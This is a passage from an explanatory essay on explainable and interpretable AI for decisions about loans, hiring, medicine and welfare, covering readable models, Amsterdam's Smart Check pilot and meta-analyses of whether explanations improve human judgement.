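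Other tools give shorter readings. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" that lists concepts represented in a model's middle layers, and they found that it recovered intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions. In his December update, Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A bank or hospital with less expertise has even less reason to treat such a translation as the true explanation of a decision.

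### A ranked applicant and a written rationale

Suppose an employer's language model ranks 500 job applicants, shortlists 100 and writes a rationale for each choice. It ranks one candidate first for "outstanding project management". The employer can check this by removing the project management experience from the application and running the model again. If the candidate still comes first, now for "exceptional teamwork", the project management experience wasn't necessary for the ranking. One strong candidate could have enough other merits to explain this. But if most of the shortlisted candidates keep their places and get new reasons when the employer repeats the test on them, the rationales probably describe good candidates in general, not how the model chose them.

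The employer should also test criteria that the rationales never mention. It could add a one-year career gap to each shortlisted application in turn, leaving the other 499 unchanged. Suppose 30 of the 100 candidates drop off the shortlist and only 6 of their rationales mention the gap. Language models can give different results on identical inputs, so the employer also reruns the original applications and finds that about 5 candidates drop off by chance. The gap then probably accounts for about 25 of the exclusions, and at least 19 of these had rationales that did not mention it.

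Before using a model to rank patients, a hospital could run the same test on past records, for instance by changing whether a patient arrived by ambulance. It should do so even if developers have aligned the model to chosen triage attributes. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when a model cites the principles it was trained on, nobody can reliably verify that those principles caused the decision. In their survey of 150 people in the US, over half rated truthful explanations of the actual decision process as essential or very desirable for AI that allocates kidneys. A fluent rationale can satisfy a patient or nurse who wants such an explanation even if it doesn't describe how the model decided, and it may also affect how far the nurse relies on the ranking.

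Sometimes the employer can ensure that the stated reasons determine the outcome. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program, and running the program produces the answer. Similarly, an employer could have the model extract each candidate's qualifications and years of experience, and then use a published formula to rank the candidates. Anyone could check how the formula produced the ranking. The model might still misread an application, or credit the same experience less generously when the candidate has a different name, but the employer could compare each extracted fact with the application.

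## Models people can read and correct

An employer who ranks candidates by a published formula is using a readable model, and so is a bank that lends by model A. The rule that people read is also the rule that produces the score. As long as the institution really runs the rule it publishes, the explanation is faithful, which is the first step in the argument from explanations to aligned decisions. It is less clear whether readable models are accurate enough to use, and whether people who read them notice when the criteria are wrong.

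### What readable models look like

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduces one that estimates whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Its five terms include one point for having at least two prior arrests, one for being 18 to 24 at release and minus one for being 40 or older. The card's table of risks follows the formula

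risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 26.9%.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person checks in order until one applies. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
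2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Both models look like something an official could have written by hand, but an algorithm found each of them by searching a huge number of candidates. CORELS looks for the rule list *f* that minimises

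(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule removes errors in at least 1% of cases. The scorecard algorithm makes a similar trade-off, but uses a smoother measure of error and restricts points to whole numbers from −10 to 10. These searches are hard. One of Rudin's collaborators, a physician, spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand, adding, dropping and rounding terms.

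Generalised additive models replace the points with curves:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The algorithm learns a separate curve *f* for each feature *x*, and a reader can look at the curves one at a time. Model A is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Model C, whose points for income dip at an income of 45, also has this form. Its SHAP values didn't show the dip, but a chart of its income curve would show it clearly. Model B doesn't fit the formula, because the effect of a missed payment depends on savings. It needs an extra term for that pair of features, and a developer can display this term as a coloured grid. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a method that fits the single curves first and then adds terms for the pairs that best explain the remaining errors.

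None of this works directly on images, since a curve for one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. Koh and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which splits the task in two:

concepts = g(image)
grade = f(concepts)

The first part, *g*, is a neural network that estimates concepts people have named, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. The second part, *f*, which can be a plain weighted sum, grades the arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor can follow how *f* reaches the grade, but not how *g* reaches its estimates. The estimates may also carry information other than the named concepts. For example, the network could encode which hospital took the image in tiny differences in the bone spur score.

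### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that institutions should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The argument has five main premises:

1. Readable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones if the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests.
2. An explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.
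3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to make sense of the decision.
4. People struggle to combine an opaque score with facts outside the data, and complicated inputs invite mistakes.
5. Where many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably readable.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

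### Accuracy

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 factors, yet the rule list above is about as accurate on the Florida data. In 2018, FICO asked competition entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well.

Lenders nevertheless keep their boosted trees because these beat simple weighted formulas. Caruana and colleagues' results suggest that both sides may be right, depending on which readable model they mean. The table gives each model's AUC on two medical tasks. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

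| Model | Readable | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Boosted trees predict readmissions clearly better than the weighted sum, but only slightly better than the additive model with pairs. A bank that compares its trees only with a weighted sum will overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using a model people can read.

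Readable models are harder to build for images and text. Rudin limits the claim about accuracy to data with meaningful features. For images, Rudin offers a network that classifies by comparison. To identify a bird, it finds parts of the photograph that resemble parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on. The comparisons are a faithful explanation because they are the model's actual calculation. But the network also learned what counts as similar, and a viewer who sees two matched heads can't tell whether it matched their shape, colour or lighting.

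Nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model when the input is text. But an employer can get close to a concept bottleneck by using a language model only to extract facts, then applying a published formula to them.

### Faithfulness and outside facts

The premise that explanations must be partly wrong applies only to explanations that use a second model to imitate the first. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. ProPublica's formula could therefore predict the scores well and still misrepresent how COMPAS produced them.

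A counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan with savings of 10,000" can be exactly true of a model without reproducing the rest of it. Rudin objects instead that counterfactuals omit too much. If a loan officer knows something that isn't in the file, such as a job offer, the counterfactual doesn't show how much it should count. With model A, the officer can add the new salary and redo the sum.

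COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see that the factor was missing. Separately, if clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 answers, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. Shorter questionnaires would contain errors less often even if nobody could read the model, though a defendant can also check three facts more easily than 130.

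### Size and choice

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, reject the division into readable and opaque models. They point out that even a weighted sum with only ten parameters is hard to analyse, and that real applications often have hundreds or thousands of variables. They also think that the label "transparent" creates an illusion that a model is correct and free of bias. A parole scorecard from 1928, which Rudin mentions, supports the point about bias, because it openly gave prisoners points for being a "recent immigrant".

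The pneumonia model in the table has 56 terms, far more than the seven or so items that Rudin says people can handle at once. Caruana and colleagues would present the terms as a scrolling list of charts, sorted by importance. This is workable for a specialist who has an afternoon, because the model adds the terms together and the specialist can judge each one separately. It is less convincing for an applicant, or for a nurse who has two minutes. Experiments have tested more directly whether people decide better with readable models.

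The premise about equally good models is the most speculative of the five. Researchers call the set of models with nearly the best accuracy the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She suspects that such sets are common because very different algorithms often perform alike on the same data. This argument is about likelihood, and it gives no reason to expect a short rule for reading X-rays.

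Two scorecards may be equally accurate and still refuse different people for different reasons, so the data cannot determine which one to use. Rudin welcomes this, since experts can then choose the model that makes most sense to them. But choosing a scorecard partly means choosing criteria, and a bank's experts may not choose the one that its applicants would.

A readable model does not help people who are not allowed to see it. According to Rudin, COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin thinks the profits from secrecy are the one major obstacle that only policy can remove.

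### The asthma patients

The best evidence that reading a model exposes wrong criteria comes from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia. Researchers wanted to predict each patient's risk of death so hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The researchers also trained a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of them home.

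The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned to rate pregnancy as safe. The researchers used logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy.

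Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve was strangely flat between 40 and 120. When the researchers checked, they found no recorded values in that range, apparently because someone had coded all normal heart rates as zero.

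In each case, a reader who knew medicine noticed a curve that looked wrong and searched for the cause. The curve alone could not show that anything was wrong, and for lung disease and chest pain the researchers still recommended investigating before changing anything. A wrong criterion that looks sensible would not prompt anyone to investigate. If the health-care score that predicted cost had been an additive model, doctors would probably have approved of all its curves.

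Whether the asthma term is wrong also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they actually get. It needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment, because doctors want to know how patients would fare without that care, which the data don't show.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

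SHAP might also have revealed the asthma rule. Its explanation of a neural network's score for a patient with asthma would probably have included asthma among the features that lowered the predicted risk. But somebody would have had to look at the explanation for such a patient, whereas an additive model shows the asthma term to everyone who reads it.

Zech and colleagues found that a network for diagnosing X-rays was using the word "portable" on the images, which identifies the equipment, not the disease. Rudin believes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

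Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models that demonstrably relied on an artificial cue, then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the cue to someone who did not know what to look for. All three were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to point to, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also indicated that a model relied on a cue when it did not. LIME's success with the word "Posting" in religious posts was an easier case, because the reader could see the word and knew it was irrelevant.

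Another approach is to have software compare a model's explanations with human ones across thousands of images. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, start with the set of pixels *H* that people consider relevant and the set *S* that a heat map highlights. They measure the overlap as

|H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

which is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if they are identical. A second measure checks only whether the single most important pixel lies inside *H*. Averaging either one over a dataset gives an estimate of how often the model looks in the right place.

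To test this, the researchers added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images in which the colour matched the digit and another on images with random colours. On test images with matching colours, the networks were almost equally accurate, at 99.6% and 98.1%. But in the heat maps, the most important pixel was part of the digit in only 4.8% of images for the network trained on matching colours, compared with 69.9% for the one trained on random colours. When the researchers randomised the colours in the test images, the accuracy of the network trained on matching colours fell to 46.1%.

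This method found the flaw without anyone suspecting coloured squares, but somebody had to mark the relevant pixels in advance, and it can detect only cues outside them. If the digit itself had been coloured, the method would have missed a network that used the colour. Even the sound network's most important pixel was outside the digit in 30% of images, so a moderately low score may come from a noisy heat map rather than a bad model. Biecek and Samek make a similar point about medical images, where a mismatch between an explanation and an expert's marking can come from the explanation method or the model, and several explanations may be equally valid.

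### Three ways to correct a model

The simplest correction is to edit a term. Caruana and colleagues can delete the asthma curve from their model, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. If a bank using model A thinks one missed payment should offset 5,000 of income instead of 20,000, it can reduce the penalty from 10 points to 2.5. The refused applicant's score then rises from 18 to 25.5, which is still too low for approval.

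Deleting the asthma feature and retraining may work less well than editing the finished curve. Without the feature, the algorithm could assign part of the same misleading effect to wheezing or chronic lung disease, where the error would be harder to find.

The usual accuracy test cannot show that the asthma correction is an improvement. The test patients with asthma also went to intensive care, so a model that rates them as high-risk will predict their deaths less accurately. The argument for the correction depends on medical knowledge about what would have happened if they had stayed at home.

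A concept bottleneck lets a person correct an individual case. If the network misses a bone spur, the radiologist enters it, and the second part of the model recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the network's estimates with the recorded values, which made the final grades significantly more accurate. Even without corrections, the models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. The benefit in a clinic would probably be smaller, because a real radiologist would make some mistakes. Correcting one case also doesn't change the network, so it would miss the same kind of spur in the next patient.

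The third method changes what a network learns. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), have people mark inputs as irrelevant and penalise the network for responding to them. Apart from a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

Σₙ error(xₙ) + λ × Σₙ Σ_d [ Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₖ(xₙ) ]²

Here *n* runs over the training examples, *d* over the inputs and *k* over the possible answers. *A* is 1 if someone has marked the input as irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability the network gives to each answer. The derivative measures how much those probabilities change when the input changes slightly. The penalty is zero if small changes to the marked inputs don't affect the probabilities, and λ sets how much accuracy on the training data the developer will give up to reduce the penalty.

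Ross and colleagues report that the resulting models did much better when conditions changed between training and testing. The digit experiment by Bang and colleagues illustrates how much this can matter, since only the network that ignored colour kept its accuracy when the colours changed. However, they trained that network by randomising the colours, not by using a penalty.

The penalty's formula covers only small changes around the training examples, so a network can satisfy the penalty and still react to a large change. The formula also does nothing about features that can stand in for a marked input such as postcode.

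Reading a model can also lead to better data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved significantly when the team interpreted the results, found mistakes in the data and reprocessed it. Rudin gives no separate figure for how much readability contributed, but the heart rates coded as zero show how such a mistake can be found.

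### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a readable model, Smart Check, on people applying for welfare. Caseworkers pass suspicious applications to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. Smart Check would take over the initial screening. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. The city also wanted to avoid another scandal, after an earlier national system contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

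The model was an explainable boosting machine, from the same family as the additive model for pneumonia. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it used 15 features and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city promised that the algorithm would show which data had led to each flag. An investigator would then check the flag, a second would examine the application, and another employee would make the decision.

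In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that treating year of birth as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. The developers then removed age and reduced the number of variables. Openness about the model allowed the council to challenge the criterion, but a list of the inputs would probably have been enough, without any curves.

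The council also considered it disproportionate to use so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. One member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters, "We distrusted it from the start." In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, but the city continued.

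Reading the model did not reveal its most serious bias either. None of the 15 features recorded nationality or gender. The city discovered the problem by running the model on past applications, having experts re-examine the ones it flagged and comparing the errors between groups. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for this first version:

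| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that experts considered about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants worth investigating. When such rates differ, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The rates also come from human judgements that the city described as subjective.

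The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear a similar burden of needless investigations. That criterion is defensible, but no chart of the model could have shown whether it was the right one. The developers weighted the training cases according to nationality and whether each case had deserved investigation. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had nearly the same share of wrongful flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

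These gains did not last. In the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating. The threshold was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance, since there were so few applications.

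Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The sources disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which a fair comparison would require. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail, based on totals from the city, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

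In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, sees this as a weakness of the decision. Caseworkers' criteria are at least as hard to inspect as a model's, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

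Many critics would not have accepted a fairer version of Smart Check either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems only slightly and did not change their fundamental rejection of them. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam against continuing, has asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied. Such a model could be as readable as Smart Check and use many of the same features, but it would have a different target.

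## Whether explanations improve human judgement

Amsterdam planned for Smart Check to show investigators which data had led to each flag. This helps applicants only if investigators judge flags better when they see the reasons. That assumption is the second step in the argument from explanations to aligned decisions, and researchers have tested it in dozens of experiments, on tasks from predicting loan repayments to reading brain scans. People who receive AI advice with an explanation usually do better than people who work alone, but only slightly better than people who receive the same advice without one.

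### What an experiment compares

An experimenter can have people work alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice and an explanation. Comparing explained advice with no help measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. To measure what the explanation adds, the experimenter has to compare explained advice with unexplained advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Adding the heat maps to the prediction raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only figure, the whole 6-point improvement could be mistaken for an effect of the heat maps. The surgeons went through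 the conditions in sequence, so practice may account for part of the gains.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* separates these effects more carefully. Intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients they saw only the medical data, and for others they also saw an AI recommendation, with or without the features behind it. In a fourth condition, they received information from human colleagues instead, which helps distinguish a response to AI from a response to any second opinion.

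### Right and wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Suppose a loan officer and an AI system judge the same 100 past applications, and the bank knows how each loan turned out. The officer judges 70 correctly, and the system judges 80 correctly.

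| Officer's own answer | System's advice | Applications | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 60 | right decision | underreliance |
| wrong | right | 20 | right decision | underreliance |
| right | wrong | 10 | overreliance | right decision |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | overreliance | right decision |

In practice the officer will rarely reject advice that matches their own answer, so the 30 disagreements matter most. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures for such cases. Relative AI reliance, *r*, is the share of the officer's mistakes that the officer corrects after seeing right advice. Relative self-reliance, *s*, is the share of right answers that the officer keeps despite wrong advice. If the officer changes an answer only when the system disagrees, then

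right decisions = 60 + 20 × r + 10 × s

An officer who follows the advice in half of the disagreements, whether or not it is right, makes 75 right decisions, while one who can always tell right advice from wrong makes 90.

Now suppose an explanation is persuasive but uninformative, and the officer starts giving way in 80% of disagreements. The number of right decisions rises to 78, although the officer is no better at recognising wrong advice. If the officer had been right about 80 applications and the system about 70, the same explanation would have reduced right decisions from 75 to 72. Someone who gives way at the same rate whether the system is right or wrong has *r* + *s* = 1, so a sum above 1 is better evidence of judgement than a rise in accuracy.

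Many experiments cannot show whether explanations cause overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so participants could do best by accepting all of it. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could have different effects.

### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The participants in these studies chose between given answers, and the researchers assigned different people to different conditions. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice could affect their later answers. To compare different tasks, Haag divided each difference in accuracy by the amount that accuracy varied between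 people:

g = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation

A small correction prevents this measure from exaggerating the effect in small studies. The table shows the results and the chance that a randomly chosen person who received advice with explanations scores higher than one from the comparison group.

| Explained advice compared with | Difference *g* | 95% interval | Chance of a higher score |
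|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64.3% |
| Advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |
| Advice alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51.4% |
| Advice alone, some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 53.1% |
| Advice alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 57.8% |

The chances come from the formula Φ(*g* / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If explanations made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

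If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, AI advice with explanations would raise their average accuracy by 5.2 points compared with no support, but by only 0.9 points compared with the same advice without them. The explanations would therefore lead to about one more right decision in every 110.

The comparison with no support covers about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with advice alone covers about 7,700. Leaving out any single result hardly changes either average, but the small effect of explanations depends partly on weaker studies. Haag assessed the risk that flaws in design or reporting, such as excluding participants after assigning them to groups, had distorted each study's results. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk.

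The high-risk studies reported by far the largest benefit from explanations. Without them, the average falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant. Haag calls the effect in the middle group significant (*p* = 0.02), but this is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. The benefit is therefore probably smaller than 0.09, and the better studies are compatible with no benefit.

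Compared with advice alone, explanations had an average effect of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions was significantly above zero, but the three effects did not differ significantly from one another, so this is weak evidence that attributions work best. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence about whether people decide better with readable models. Haag suggests that future research compare the two.

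In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had found similar averages across nine articles. People performed 0.59 standard deviations better with explained AI advice than with no support, and 0.07 better than with advice alone (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). They also estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in another study could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations may therefore help considerably in some studies and do harm in others, even though the average effect is close to zero.

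The two analyses distinguish advice from explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted some confidence scores as explanations, while Haag allowed them in the comparison group. An explanation has less to add if people already know how confident the system is.

Most single experiments are too small to settle whether explanations improve human judgement. A researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. The 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants each, across all groups. Twenty of the 22 used novices.

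All these averages also depend on what researchers counted as the right answer. If researchers tested explanations of the health-care score this way and checked doctors' answers against future costs, an explanation that helped doctors predict costs would count as a success, even if it led them to overlook the sickest patients.

### People and AI together

If the aim is only to get the most right answers, explained advice should also beat the AI system working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined this in 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

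People and AI together did best when the people were better at the task than the AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% on their own and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

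If this is right, it is hard for explanations to help. The people who most need help judging advice know the least about the task, and they may not know enough to judge an explanation either. A loan officer who doesn't know that missed payments matter more in some trades than in others will not notice that an explanation ignores this.

The newest evidence covers generative AI, including language models that explain their answers in prose. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, as with earlier AI, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

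In this analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. However, the gain is measured against people working alone, and the analysis compares different experiments rather than people randomly assigned to see explanations or not. For instance, workers recruited through online platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did. If the experiments with explanations used fewer such workers, explanations would seem to help even if they did nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory for reasons like these.

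Sun distinguishes the plausibility and faithfulness of a language model's explanation from its utility, which is whether it helps people achieve their goal. A bank that buys a language model to advise loan officers would have to test utility separately, by giving some officers the recommendation with its rationale and others the recommendation alone.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The average effect of explanations matters less if they help people notice serious errors. A randomised trial tested whether they do, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

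The clinicians judged two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three they came from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray the model was using.

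Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Adding the changes that the researchers measured gives these results:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians' accuracy about 4 points lower than if they had never seen the biased model.

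These heat maps were poorly suited to revealing the bias, because a heat map cannot display the age rule "80 or over". At best, it can highlight a part of the X-ray that has little to do with pneumonia, and the clinician must then recognise this as a sign of a fault. A sentence saying that age had raised the prediction might have worked better, though age is also a plausible risk factor for pneumonia. The result is therefore stronger evidence about heat maps than about explanations in general, but many medical systems offer heat maps as their explanations.

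### Professionals who could hand over the decision

Explanations had a much larger effect in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which reports two experiments on delegation. For each case, participants chose whether to make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI system whose answer they could not see.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of four flats. A randomly chosen group first saw a chart for each feature, such as living space, showing how it affected the model's price. The researchers used SHAP to produce the charts from boosted trees, but the charts resembled the curves of an additive model. Agents who saw no charts expected 54.2% of their estimates to be within 10% of the listing price, but only 10.8% were. Those who saw the charts expected 43.7%, and 14.4% were. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but overconfidence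 was 29.3 points among agents who saw the charts, compared with 43.3 among those who didn't.

The less confident agents delegated 54% of flats instead of 41%. The average error across all flats, including the delegated ones, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The few charts therefore helped a lot, but the agents would have done better still by delegating everything, because the AI's average error when it priced every flat was about €114,000.

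In the second experiment, which is closer to the case of the refused loan, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. Explanations again reduced overconfidence, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. Confidence fell by 6.5 points for loans that people usually judged wrongly and by 3.6 points for those they usually judged correctly, so the participants had become somewhat better at recognising which loans they were likely to misjudge.

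Confidence fell mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from the participant's own. The researchers imagine a loan officer who learns that the system gives considerable weight to whether an applicant is a new client. She had thought this mattered less, so she begins to doubt her judgement of new clients and leaves more of their applications to the system.

This is an improvement if the system is right about new clients. The researchers warn that the same process could mislead her if the system has learned an accidental pattern. She might also have given less weight to whether a client was new because the bank wanted to treat new clients fairly. In that case, the explanation has led her to drop a criterion the bank wanted her to apply, and dropping it could make her predictions of repayment more accurate.

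### The cost of checking

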